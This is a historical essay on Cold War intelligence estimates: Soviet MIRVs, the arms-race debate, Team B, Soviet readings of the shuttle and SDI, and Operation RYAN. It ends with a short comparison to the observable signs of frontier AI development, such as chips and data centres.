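The Soviets conducted their eighth three-warhead test in September 1969. Nixon wrote beside Kissinger's report of it, "We'd better keep a close eye on this", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. By April 1970 the Soviets had conducted seventeen tests, a number that a CIA memorandum that November described as usual for a complete Soviet development programme.

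The multiple-warhead SS-9 carried MRVs. In May 1972, the American *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) described the Soviets as developing "MRVs not MIRVs". A planning paper circulated by NATO (1973) says that only the single-warhead versions of the SS-9 had the yield and accuracy to attack hardened targets, and that there were too few of them to threaten the Minuteman force significantly. By then, Nixon had traded away most of Safeguard in the 1972 arms agreements.

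CIA analysts had therefore read the tests correctly, though the NIE fairly summarized the evidence in 1969 by not taking a position. Soviet statements would not have helped much. CIA's *Response to Soviet MIRV Claim* explains that Soviet negotiators used the same expression, roughly "separating warhead", for both kinds of system.

Soviet MIRVs arrived on newer missiles. Russell Jack Smith dates the first test to 1974, but Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, had announced one in August 1973. Kieninger argues in *Diverting the Arms Race* that Nixon and Kissinger had counted on American MIRVs to restore superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviets would catch up. The 1969 estimators had judged the pace better. They wrote that if the three-warhead SS-9 was only an MRV, the Soviets would probably develop a new system that could attack silos, and that it was unlikely to be ready before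 1972.

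## Did inflated estimates drive the arms race?

Exaggerated estimates explain the early growth of the American missile force less well than some later decisions, especially the American move to multiple warheads. People often blame the nuclear arms race on these estimates. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for example, holds that belief in the missile gap set off an American "sprint" for ICBMs, which better intelligence could have delayed. But the American missile programmes kept growing after better intelligence arrived in September 1961, and for the next ten years the Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet launchers were usually too low.

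### What the claim requires

An inflated estimate fuels an arms race only if it leads one side to buy weapons it would not have bought on an accurate estimate, and the rival responds by building something it would not otherwise have built. Inflated forecasts probably led Congress to vote extra money for B-52s in 1956, but the Soviets were already turning to missiles and did not build a matching bomber force.

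Lewis Richardson, a British mathematician, had put the idea of a spiral into equations between the world wars. If x and y are what two countries spend on arms, a simple version is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, a and b measure how strongly cost holds each one back, and g and h represent their other reasons to arm. Spending settles at a steady level if kl is less than ab, and grows without limit if kl is greater.

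In this model, modest exaggeration on both sides can greatly increase spending. Suppose that a and b are 1, k and l are 0.8, and g and h are 10. Each country's spending settles at 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50. If each overestimates the other's spending by 20 percent, it reacts as if k or l were 0.96, and spending settles at 250. If each overestimates by 30 percent, spending rises without limit.

The model assumes that a government always answers more weapons with more weapons. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, objects that a large enough threat can make a response look futile, which was McNamara's main argument against a full missile defence. He also mocks a 1958 study in which the Soviets needed 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West might then build half a million. Half a million would have cost more than the American national product,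 and a government would have found better uses for the money long before that point.

### Kennedy's missiles

When Kennedy and McNamara took office in January 1961, they wanted to close the supposed missile gap quickly. According to Shapley's *Promise and Power*, a biography of McNamara, the fastest way was to speed up production of the submarine-launched Polaris missile. The mistaken estimate of Soviet missiles probably contributed to their decision to do so. But they also knew from RAND's work that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground, and missiles hidden at sea would be harder to destroy, however many ICBMs the Soviets had.

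McNamara settled the number of Minuteman missiles after the missile gap had been disproved. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalls that the head of the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 and the Air Force's chief cut this to 3,000. McNamara recommended 1,000, which is what the country bought. Carl Kaysen, on the National Security Council staff, thought that about 400 would be enough, and McNamara says that Kaysen "may well have been right".

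He says that missiles ordered in 1962 would take five to seven years to reach their silos, so he had to plan for the Soviet force of the late 1960s. He estimated how many missiles the Soviets could produce by then and prepared for what he calls the "most probable worst case".

The missile gap forecasts had also started from production capacity, but the Pentagon's February 1962 forecast was about right. It predicted 350 to 650 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1967, and there turned out to be about 570. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) gives a total of 1,254 for 1970, based on Soviet records. So the Minuteman decision does not fit well with the claim that inflated estimates drove the arms race, unless the Soviets built that many launchers because of Minuteman.

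McNamara said openly that he was planning for the worst. In a 1967 speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, he said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case", but also that he believed the Soviets were not seeking a first-strike capability. A Pentagon paper on the 1967 to 1971 budgets, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, lists seven major issues for the nuclear forces and relates five mainly to the threat in the latest NIEs and two to a possible, more severe threat. Readers could therefore tell the expected threat from the one McNamara wanted to insure against.

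McNamara bought many extra weapons as insurance. He calculated how many American weapons a Soviet attack might destroy and added the number needed to retaliate afterwards. In the WGBH interview, he admits that he exaggerated how much damage Soviet leaders would accept, and so bought a much larger force than deterrence needed. By his own 1967 figures, 400 one-megaton weapons could destroy half of Soviet industry, and American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons.

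### Threat, politics or bargaining?

Fear of a surprise attack explains the kind of weapons Kennedy bought. McNamara (1963) told NATO that the American strategic force would have ten times as many bases in 1967 as in 1961, and that most of them would be protected against nuclear attack.

Politics is a better explanation than that fear for why McNamara bought 1,000 Minuteman missiles when 400 might have been enough. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and McNamara recalled constant pressure from Congress to buy more. A critic in The New York Review of Books called his "surrender to Kennedy on the missile gap" a victory of politics over reason.

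The Air Force also pressed for more Minuteman missiles and a new bomber, the B-70. McNamara had adopted a strategy of aiming at Soviet forces before cities, which made every new Soviet missile another target. According to Shapley, the services used this strategy to justify larger forces of their own. A force of 1,000 missiles looked moderate next to requests for 3,000 and 10,000.

McNamara plays down politics in his account, and his memory is not always reliable. He says his view in early 1961 matched the CIA's, but the CIA still believed at the time that the Soviet force was much larger. His admission about Kaysen is more convincing because it counts against his own decision. If 400 missiles might have been enough, pressure from Congress and the Air Force was probably a bigger reason for the other 600 than any intelligence estimate.

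### How Moscow responded

The timing of the Soviet build-up is consistent with a response to Kennedy's weapons programmes. The Soviet ICBM force grew about sixfold between mid-1963 and mid-1967, roughly when missiles ordered in response would have been ready. But Soviet leaders had apparently held back the SS-6 to wait for a better missile, so they may have been planning a large force before Kennedy took office.

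McNamara thinks the Soviets were frightened. He puts the American advantage in strategic warheads in the early 1960s at about 20 to 1 and says Soviet leaders believed the United States wanted a first-strike capability. That belief had some basis, since he told Kennedy in November 1962 that the Air Force was asking for missiles as part of a first-strike force, and advised against it. This makes it plausible that Soviet leaders reacted to the American build-up, but it is not evidence of what they decided.

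Some American officials thought Moscow wanted only parity, to avoid negotiating from weakness, according to Time's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap*. If they were right, buying 1,000 Minuteman missiles instead of 400 gave the Soviets a higher number to match.

The evidence is better for the 1970s. Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who worked on the arms industry. The papers show that Soviet leaders argued in the late 1960s and early 1970s over whether to keep a vulnerable force, which would be useful only if it fired first, or build one that could survive an attack. The leaders chose missiles with multiple warheads in hardened silos. They approved three different types, largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and save money on converting silos. Podvig concludes that the inertia of the Soviet arms industry was the main cause of the build-up.

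He makes a good case about the number of missiles. But the Soviets were hardening their silos against American warheads, so American forces did affect *what* they built.

### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

Wohlstetter, whose 1959 article had warned that American bombers were vulnerable, tested the belief that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. He collected 51 long-term forecasts from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements to Congress and compared them with what the Soviets had deployed by mid-1972. He preferred these statements to the NIEs because the Secretary used them to justify his budget. The Secretary had also said that his high figures exceeded the highest in the NIEs.

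| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Forecasts whose high figure exceeded the actual number | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average high figure, as a share of the actual number | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Average middle figure, as a share of the actual number | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Average middle forecast of growth, as a share of actual growth | 0.33 | 0.47 | – | – |

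The last row leaves out launchers the Soviets had already built or started when the forecast was made. Forecasters could see most of those, so predicting growth beyond them is the harder test. The Soviets added three times as many ICBMs as the middle forecasts implied.

He gives two reasons for the low figures. Embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed forecasters to the opposite extreme, and many Americans assumed the Soviets shared their view that a couple of hundred missiles, enough to destroy the other side's main cities, were all anyone needed. In 1965, when the Soviets had about 200 ICBMs, McNamara told an interviewer that there was no sign they wanted a force as large as America's.

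The finding is sound for launchers and bombers, and the CIA's review of its forecasts from the 1960s reached the same conclusion on ICBMs. But many of the 51 forecasts are successive guesses about the same Soviet force, so they don't amount to 51 independent tests. The forecasts also begin in 1962, after the bomber and missile gaps, and cover only offensive weapons.

For defensive weapons, the error went the other way. A *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described a Soviet system near Leningrad and across the European Soviet Union that might be meant to stop missiles, bombers or both. The United States treated a full Soviet missile defence as a serious possibility. As a hedge, it sped up Poseidon, a new submarine missile, and decided to produce Minuteman III, which carried three separately aimed warheads, because many warheads are harder to stop than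 a few. The Soviet system turned out to be for shooting down aircraft.

Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, made this sequence central to the best-known reply to Wohlstetter. His grandson summarises the reply in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019). The elder Warnke did not dispute the figures. He compared the two countries to "apes on a treadmill", each copying the other. The Americans had responded to Soviet missile defences with multiple warheads and defences of their own, and Moscow had begun to take similar steps. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its programmes and see whether the Soviets did the same.

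Multiple warheads (MIRVs) are a much better example of a race fed by overestimates than the missile gap is. American planners feared more missile defences than the Soviets built and bought MIRVs partly for that reason, and the Soviets deployed their own from 1974. But the Americans kept deploying MIRVs after a 1972 treaty limited Soviet defences, so fear of those defences can't have been their only motive. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agrees with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but thinks the popular belief in one is not unreasonable because each country watched the other's programmes so closely.

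### Team B

By the mid-1970s, some critics thought the NIEs still understated the Soviet threat. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers proposed that an independent group re-examine the evidence. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, refused, according to the online encyclopedia article *Team B*. He doubted that an improvised group could do better than the agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to try it.

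The group that examined Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, first met on 18 August 1976 and reported that December. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), says that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The members had twelve weeks or less and admitted that this was not enough.

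A panel chosen in this way was likely to report a greater threat whether or not there was one, so its conclusion is weak evidence. Team B also complained that estimators relied on technical data and then guessed at Soviet aims by mirror-imaging, in particular by assuming that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as mutual suicide because Americans did. The forecasts of the 1960s show, however, that this was a real weakness. Team B itself concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Podvig's documents contradict this, showing that Soviet planners worked mainly on how to retaliate.

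Its more specific claims did badly too:

- **Bombers.** Team B expected "perhaps 500" Backfires, a new medium-to-long-range bomber, by early 1984. To get there from the twenty-odd then in service, the Soviets would have had to build nearly 70 a year. They had 235 in 1984. Team B also suspected that the Backfire was meant for attacks on the United States as well as on Europe and China. It listed good evidence against this, including a shortage of tanker aircraft and little training in refuelling, but gave more weight to the fact that the bomber *could* refuel in flight.
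- **Missile accuracy.** The agencies thought that the first Soviet MIRVs had a miss distance of about 470 metres. After Team B challenged them, they generally assumed about 400. According to Podvig, the true figure was 650 to 700. If the truth was 700 metres, the old estimate overstated K, the measure of a warhead's power against a silo, by a factor of 2.2 and the new one by 3.1.
- **Submarine detection.** The NIE gave the Soviets little chance of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B found it hard to understand why such a large research effort had not produced a system, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that did not rely on sound. No system able to track the American submarine force ever appeared.
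- **Directed energy.** Team B described Soviet research on lasers and particle beams for missile defence as being of a size "difficult to overestimate". It inferred from the spending that the Soviets expected success sooner than the Americans did. The research did not lead to a working missile defence.

On submarines, Team B was right that the chance of a Soviet breakthrough was not zero, and that a confident ten-year forecast about a poorly understood technology was unusual. But it treated the absence of a system as a hint that the Soviets were hiding one. The Air Force had reasoned in much the same way about missile sites in 1961.

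### The site at Semipalatinsk

Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, briefed Team B. He believed the Soviets were developing a particle-beam weapon that could destroy incoming warheads at a research site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Satellite photographs of the site showed a building with very thick walls and large steel spheres. Keegan's analysts thought the spheres would contain nuclear explosions that powered the beam. Other government scientists doubted this. After he retired in 1977, Keegan made his case in public.

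American scientists visited the site after the Cold War and learned that the Soviets had used it to test nuclear rocket engines. Such an engine heats gas in a reactor and blows it out of a nozzle, so testing one also requires heavy shielding and large gas tanks. Keegan's analysts were right that the Soviets were doing something expensive and nuclear there. But the walls and spheres were about as likely at a rocket site as at a weapon site, so the analysts could not use them to tell which it was.

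### What Team B changed

Garthoff, quoted in *Team B*, later wrote that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong. That judgment is too harsh on Team B's complaint about mirror-imaging. In its 2025 introduction to excerpts from the *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), the National Institute for Public Policy still praises the exercise for exposing that habit. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined both sides' procedures and declined to judge whose estimates were right.

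The agencies did underestimate one important thing at the time, the share of Soviet output that went to the military. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power*, an essay on intelligence about the Soviet economy, recounts that in 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of that share from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. The change reflected a higher estimate of what Soviet forces cost, not of their size.

After 1976 the NIEs moved closer to Team B's view of Soviet aims. In 1981 they judged that the Soviets could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman silos by aiming two warheads at each. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that level in 1991. Fear of this "window of vulnerability" influenced the American decision to build a new, more survivable ICBM, the MX. The Soviets later deployed missiles with a miss distance of about 220 metres, but approved them only in 1983, which would fit a response to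 the American programmes. Podvig, however, attributes the Soviet build-up mainly to inertia.

That same year a presidential commission reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It still recommended deploying the MX in the Minuteman silos that had been considered too vulnerable.

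## How well did Soviet analysts read American technology?

Soviet analysts had far more to read than their American counterparts. American plans for weapons and spacecraft appeared in congressional reports, budget documents and trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*, so the difficulty was deciding what to believe. When Soviet specialists assessed the space shuttle and Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan, they did most of the calculations well. They were much worse at explaining why the United States was funding these projects. Their advice also competed with advice from design bureaus that wanted contracts.

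### The shuttle's strange economics

President Nixon approved the space shuttle in early 1972. NASA said a reusable spacecraft would make launches much cheaper. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the leading Soviet space research institute, TsNIIMash, explained his staff's doubts in a 1995 interview quoted in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*. The Americans had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit, but now planned 60 flights a year that would carry up 1,770 tons and bring back 820. They promised to cut costs tenfold, but TsNIIMash calculated that the shuttle would save nothing. Mozzhorin concluded that it "clearly had a focused military goal".

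His institute was right to doubt the savings. The shuttle flew a little over 130 missions in 30 years, fewer than five a year. But people can also back an uneconomic project because they believe their own optimistic figures, which is how The Space Review explains NASA's promises.

Mozzhorin's staff looked for a purpose that would justify bringing 14 tons back from orbit on a single flight. They decided that the Americans wanted to test large laser and particle-beam weapons in space and return them to Earth for modification. (In the same decade, American Air Force analysts mistook a Soviet rocket-engine site for a beam-weapon project.)

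Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, mathematicians at the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, proposed a different purpose for the space shuttle in a 1976 study, which The Space Review's *Target Moscow* describes in detail. They calculated that the shuttle made up about two-thirds of the mass that reached orbit, so a throwaway rocket of similar size could carry about three times the payload. The shuttle also manoeuvred poorly in space. The only advantage they found was that it could glide 2,040 kilometres to the side of its path in the atmosphere, compared with 200 to 500 kilometres for a capsule.

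The Air Force had asked for that distance so that a shuttle could land back at its launch site after one polar orbit. A shuttle launched from Vandenberg, an Air Force base in California, would circle the Earth in about 90 minutes. In that time the Earth turns 22.5 degrees, which at Vandenberg's latitude moves the base about 2,060 kilometres east. The shuttle would have to glide roughly that far sideways to reach it.

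The two mathematicians were therefore right that the Air Force wanted single-orbit flights. They decided that the shuttle was probably a bomber or reconnaissance craft. In their bombing scenario, it would approach Moscow from the south, while most Soviet early-warning radars faced north. It would dive to 67 kilometres, release a nuclear bomb, fire its engines to climb back out of the atmosphere and glide home to California.

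The shuttle's cargo doors were on top and could not open during re-entry, a problem the study never mentions. Its evidence of military control was also weak. An American report had called the Defense Department an important future user of the shuttle, but a faulty translation made it the main user. The Soviet analysts found two single-orbit missions in the British magazine *Flight* and believed that one would pass over Moscow, although NASA had designed both to avoid Soviet territory. They dismissed the shuttle's scientific work as "good cover".

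Mirror-imaging probably made their conclusion seem more natural. The Soviet Union had itself tested a weapon that would enter orbit and approach the United States from the south, and it had no civilian space agency. But some Soviet engineers saw the problems with the study. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, who had designed a small spaceplane in the 1960s, called it "nonsense".

### Did the study lead to Buran?

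The Soviet government approved Buran, the Soviet shuttle, on 17 February 1976, nine days before the institute printed the first version of this study. The institute's director, Mstislav Keldysh, signed the study on 24 March. It therefore cannot have persuaded Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to build Buran, as veterans of the Soviet space programme have said it did.

The authors began work in early 1975, so their ideas could have spread before the study circulated. But by Sikharulidze's own account, Keldysh doubted the project until the authors briefed him in 1976, apparently in late March. Emil Popov, who attended many of the high-level meetings before the decision, also denied that the study played any part. The study may have strengthened officials' commitment to Buran afterwards.

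The decree of 17 February supports the broader claim that Buran was a response to a perceived military threat. Its first objective was to counter the expanding military use of space by the "likely adversary". It put the Ministry of Defence in charge of the specifications and required Buran to carry 30 tons to orbit and bring 20 tons back, similar to the American figures. But it does not name the shuttle or show whose analysis had convinced the leadership. Mozzhorin's account fits the decree, though nobody has established when his institute did the studies he describes.

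In June 1974 TsNIIMash and five other institutes concluded that a Soviet shuttle made little economic sense, but by the middle of 1975 it was central to Soviet plans for human spaceflight. Soviet leaders probably wanted to match whatever the Americans might be able to do with their shuttle, even though Soviet experts disagreed about what that was. Buran, the Soviet shuttle, took a significant share of the country's space budget for about a decade. It made one flight, without a crew, in November 1988, and the programme ended in 1992.

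American officials knew that the shuttle could alarm Moscow. In 1978 William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, argued against routinely launching it north from Florida, because it would look like an ICBM on Soviet radar. If a shuttle broke up on the way, he wrote, "a severe Soviet response cannot be discounted".

### Velikhov's scientists assess Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. It explored ways to destroy Soviet missiles and warheads in flight, using lasers, particle beams and small rockets, many of them based in space. A full system would have several layers, each attacking whatever got past the one before.

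A group of Soviet scientists learned about the speech from newspapers on their flight home from Washington. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Institute of Space Research, recalls that they had just been discussing space weapons with American scientists (*Interview with Roald Sagdeev*, War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1987). Several of the Americans had advised the White House, but none of them had hinted at the plan. The Soviet group decided to evaluate it themselves and had a first draft of their assessment by the summer.

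Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, chaired two bodies that studied SDI. One was a commission for the officials who oversaw the arms industry. According to *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017), a study based largely on the Kataev papers, the commission concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. The other was the public Committee of Soviet Scientists, where Sagdeev and the defence analyst Andrei Kokoshin led the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984) includes a summary of their November 1983 report.

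They thought the Americans could build a prototype laser weapon in eight to ten years. About 18 orbiting stations with such lasers could destroy only about 15 ICBMs if the Soviets launched a large number together. To destroy 1,000 in 100 seconds, each station would have to be far larger:

| | Prototype | Effective system |
|---|---|---|
| Laser power | 5 megawatts | 60 megawatts |
| Mirror diameter | 4 metres | 15 metres |
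| Fuel | 45 tonnes | 700–800 tonnes |

A wider mirror focuses the beam onto a smaller spot. At a given distance and wavelength, the heating of each square centimetre of the target is proportional to the laser's power times the square of the mirror's diameter. The larger laser, with 12 times the power and a mirror 3.75 times as wide, would therefore heat each square centimetre about 170 times as fast (12 × 3.75²).

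The group estimated that an effective system might need at least 50 such stations and that a single layer would cost about $400 billion. Even three layers, each stopping 90 percent of the warheads that reached it, would let through one in 1,000, or ten from an attack with 10,000. The Soviet Union could counter the system for 1 to 2 percent of its cost, for example by protecting its missiles against heat.

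Frank von Hippel, the American physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, noted that the group had worked from basic physics and Western journals such as *Aviation Week*. Secret intelligence would have added little to this part of the assessment, because the size of the mirrors and the number of stations depended mainly on physics and on how many missiles the Soviets had. The scientists' scepticism has held up well. By the end of the decade, the Americans had shifted their attention from beams to small interceptor rockets.

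### Why Soviet leaders were still afraid

Soviet leaders made SDI a central issue in arms talks. Sagdeev said later, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." If the shield would not work, Soviet leaders could have let the Americans waste their money on it.

One reason was that even a leaky defence might help an attacker. It could not stop a full Soviet strike, but it might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Sagdeev's group made this argument in 1983.

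Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, adds that Soviet leaders feared that SDI's lasers could be used against targets on the ground. In a June 1985 letter to Reagan, Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, wrote that the United States was really developing an offensive weapon that could carry out a first strike "practically instantly". The idea had some technical support, since two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, had calculated in a report about two weeks earlier that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set fire to cities within minutes.

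American physicists who briefed the State Department in March 1986 agreed that space weapons could hit ground targets, but thought that nuclear weapons would be much better at it. Reagan told Gorbachev the same thing that October. This did not reassure Gorbachev, who had written that each side judges a weapon by what it can do, whatever the other side says it is for.

Westwick argues convincingly that the Soviet fear of SDI's offensive uses was real, since it appears consistently in negotiating positions as well as in propaganda. But Soviet industry also had reasons to encourage it. One of the main sources of speculation about these uses was TsNIIMash, which belonged to the ministry that wanted to build a Soviet space-based system. TsNIIMash had earlier concluded that the shuttle was for testing beam weapons.

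### What the design bureaus proposed

Soviet leaders approved industry's reply on 15 July 1985. It consisted of two large research programmes, which were to prepare the technology for a layered missile defence by 1995 in case the country decided to deploy one:

- **D-20**, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based defences, including a new system for Moscow and short-range interceptors to protect missile silos.
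- **SK-1000**, under the Ministry of General Machine Building, covered space-based defences and weapons against satellites.

Most of the projects in SK-1000 were older than SDI. Skif, a plan for an anti-satellite laser in orbit, dated from 1976. SK-1000 also included almost every Soviet space launcher and satellite programme then under way, even the Mir space station and the Buran shuttle. Podvig thinks industry bundled these programmes with the response to SDI to secure more reliable funding.

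That December, Velikhov told reporters in Moscow that the Soviet Union was "not getting involved in any adventures" like Star Wars and would rely on cheaper countermeasures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. He and Sagdeev had been advising this, but five months earlier the government had approved programmes much closer to an imitation of SDI. An American analyst who relied on Velikhov's statement would have misread Soviet policy.

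### From Reykjavik to the missile treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons if the United States would limit its missile defence programme. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. One of the main disputes was whether the Americans could test defences in space.

Two days later the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, asked the military and industry for ways to defeat an American missile defence. Their proposals included missile engines that burned out sooner, missiles that spun so that a laser could not heat one spot, better decoys, and weapons to attack American satellites. The Soviets estimated that the Ministry of Radio Industry's part, mainly anti-satellite weapons, would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000.

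The summit also made Soviet space weapons embarrassing. Industry had hurried to prepare Skif-DM, an 80-ton test spacecraft for the laser programme. In February 1987 officials cancelled the onboard experiments that resembled weapons tests. The spacecraft was launched that May but failed to reach orbit, and by September work on its successor had stopped.

In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed a treaty that December to eliminate those missiles. Many accounts credit Gorbachev's change of position to Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident he had just released from internal exile. At a Moscow forum in February, with Gorbachev present, Sakharov criticised both SDI and the Soviet insistence on linking it to arms cuts.

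Westwick doubts that one man changed the policy, and notes that Soviet negotiators still linked SDI to cuts in long-range weapons until 1989. Podvig gives more weight to the countermeasures, which made Soviet leaders confident they could defeat an American defence if necessary. The leaders did not formally approve these programmes until the summer of 1987, after Gorbachev had separated the issues. But work had begun the previous October, and a Soviet memorandum of 27 January 1987 examined what to do if the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The countermeasures could therefore have influenced Gorbachev's decision, though the dates do not prove that they did.

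### Did SDI strain the Soviet Union?

Some American writers argue that SDI forced Soviet leaders to concede defeat in the Cold War by confronting them with a technological race they could not afford. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, claims more modestly in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that SDI played some part in ending the conflict.

Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the response to it added substantially to Soviet military spending, which was already a heavy burden. The most expensive projects had started before SDI, and most of the others never got beyond paper. He admits that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he relies on what the Soviets built and tested. He also has evidence from timing that does not depend on those figures, since Soviet officials did not discuss the cost of military programmes prominently until about 1988, after making the main decisions on SDI.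 Sagdeev likewise said that SDI would have become an economic contest only if the Soviet Union had copied it.

If an American space programme led the Soviet Union into an expensive imitation, it was more likely the shuttle than SDI. Buran, the Soviet shuttle, was one of the largest items later counted in the response to SDI, but the government had approved it seven years before Reagan announced the programme.

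The documents much more strongly support the view that SDI helped Soviet industry revive or promote projects it already wanted. Besides Skif, the July 1985 decision gave new support to a short-range missile defence whose predecessor dated from the early 1960s. Another example is Albatros, a missile whose warhead would glide through the atmosphere to evade defences. It came from the only Soviet missile design bureau with no new ICBM in development. Soviet engineers first flew the gliding warhead in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, this time as a response to a later American defence.

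Scientists did not contain the Soviet response at first. Velikhov's sceptical findings did not stop the decision of July 1985, partly because reports to the government had also recommended further research on beam weapons, and industry could quote those recommendations. Political and military leaders who worried about a new arms race had no alternative plan to offer. After Reykjavik they had serious arms talks and a detailed list of cheap countermeasures, both of which they had lacked in 1985. The scientists had been recommending countermeasures since 1983, but their advice had little effect until there was a political reason to avoid a race in space.

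### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, secretly announced an operation to detect preparations for a surprise American nuclear attack. It was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB's annual reports for 1981 and 1982, published by the National Security Archive, confirm that the operation existed. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyses the East German files that provide much of the detail.

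A KGB catalogue from the mid-1980s contained 292 indicators of a coming attack. Officers abroad had to watch military bases, presidential aircraft, blood banks and the White House parking lot. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, called the result "a vicious circle". Officers had to report alarming signs even if they did not believe them, and Moscow, frightened by the reports, asked for more.

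A list this long would produce alarms even if every officer reported honestly. If each of the 292 indicators had a 5 percent chance of appearing in a peaceful month (an invented figure), Moscow would see about 15 a month on average with no attack in preparation. To interpret that count, Moscow would need to know how many indicators normally appear, but officers required to look for alarming signs are unlikely to report that a month was ordinary.

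The KGB understood part of the problem. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a senior KGB officer, discussed RYAN with his East German colleagues in East Berlin. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records his warning that the large number of enemy measures could deceive them. About a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might need few visible preparations. Shapkin wanted the RYAN list to include only steps that an attacker could not avoid. This would have helped, because the absence of an unavoidable step is good evidence that no attack is coming.

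Historians disagree about how dangerous RYAN was. The usual account makes it central to a war scare in November 1983, when Soviet intelligence may have mistaken a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, for preparations to attack. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) argues that this account is probably wrong, and the East German files give that argument some support. On 7 November 1983, the day the exercise began, an East German report on talks with the KGB's Vladimir Kryuchkov recorded that there were still no central decisions on preventing a surprise attack, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN*. East Germany did not begin collecting intelligence for RYAN in earnest until 1985.

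But the KGB had already sent its London office detailed instructions in February 1983, and no RYAN report from that November is available to historians. The fear behind the operation was probably genuine. In June 1983 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, who had helped launch RYAN as head of the KGB, warned an American envoy four times that miscalculation could lead to nuclear war. In April 1989, sixteen months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed their missile treaty, the KGB was still compiling monthly reports on signs of a surprise attack.

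## Which signs of weapons programmes have a counterpart in AI?

In 1984 the KGB's Lev Shapkin wanted to cut the RYAN list of warning signs down to steps that an attacker could not avoid. A developer of frontier models cannot avoid getting tens of thousands of AI chips or more, then powering and cooling them. Outsiders can look for signs of these steps much as photointerpreters looked for launch pads. They can then roughly estimate a rival's computing power, but they learn much less about what its models can do.

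| Stage | Nuclear weapons | Missiles | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Uranium ore, pure calcium or graphite | Engines, guidance parts, propellant | AI chips, electricity, data, researchers |
| Production | Reactors and separation plants, some of which release telltale gases | Assembly halls, which look like other factories | Training runs, which look like other computing |
| Large facilities | Reactors, enrichment and plutonium plants | Test ranges and launch sites | Data centres with large cooling plants, generators and substations |
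| Testing | Explosions, with debris, sound and earth tremors | Flights that radar can track, with telemetry | Tests on the developer's own computers, with no outside trace |
| Deployment | Bombs in storage or at bases | Launchers that satellites can count | Public releases, which are obvious, and internal use, which is not |

Chips are the closest counterpart to uranium, because a large programme needs a lot of them and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and a single firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. In the 1940s, American analysts wrongly thought that the West controlled most of the world's usable uranium. A similar surprise with advanced chips is less likely, because a secret factory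 for them would be too large and complex to build today. But China has its own supplier, Huawei, which has overtaken the American company Nvidia as the country's main source of computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

### How much power do 100,000 chips need?

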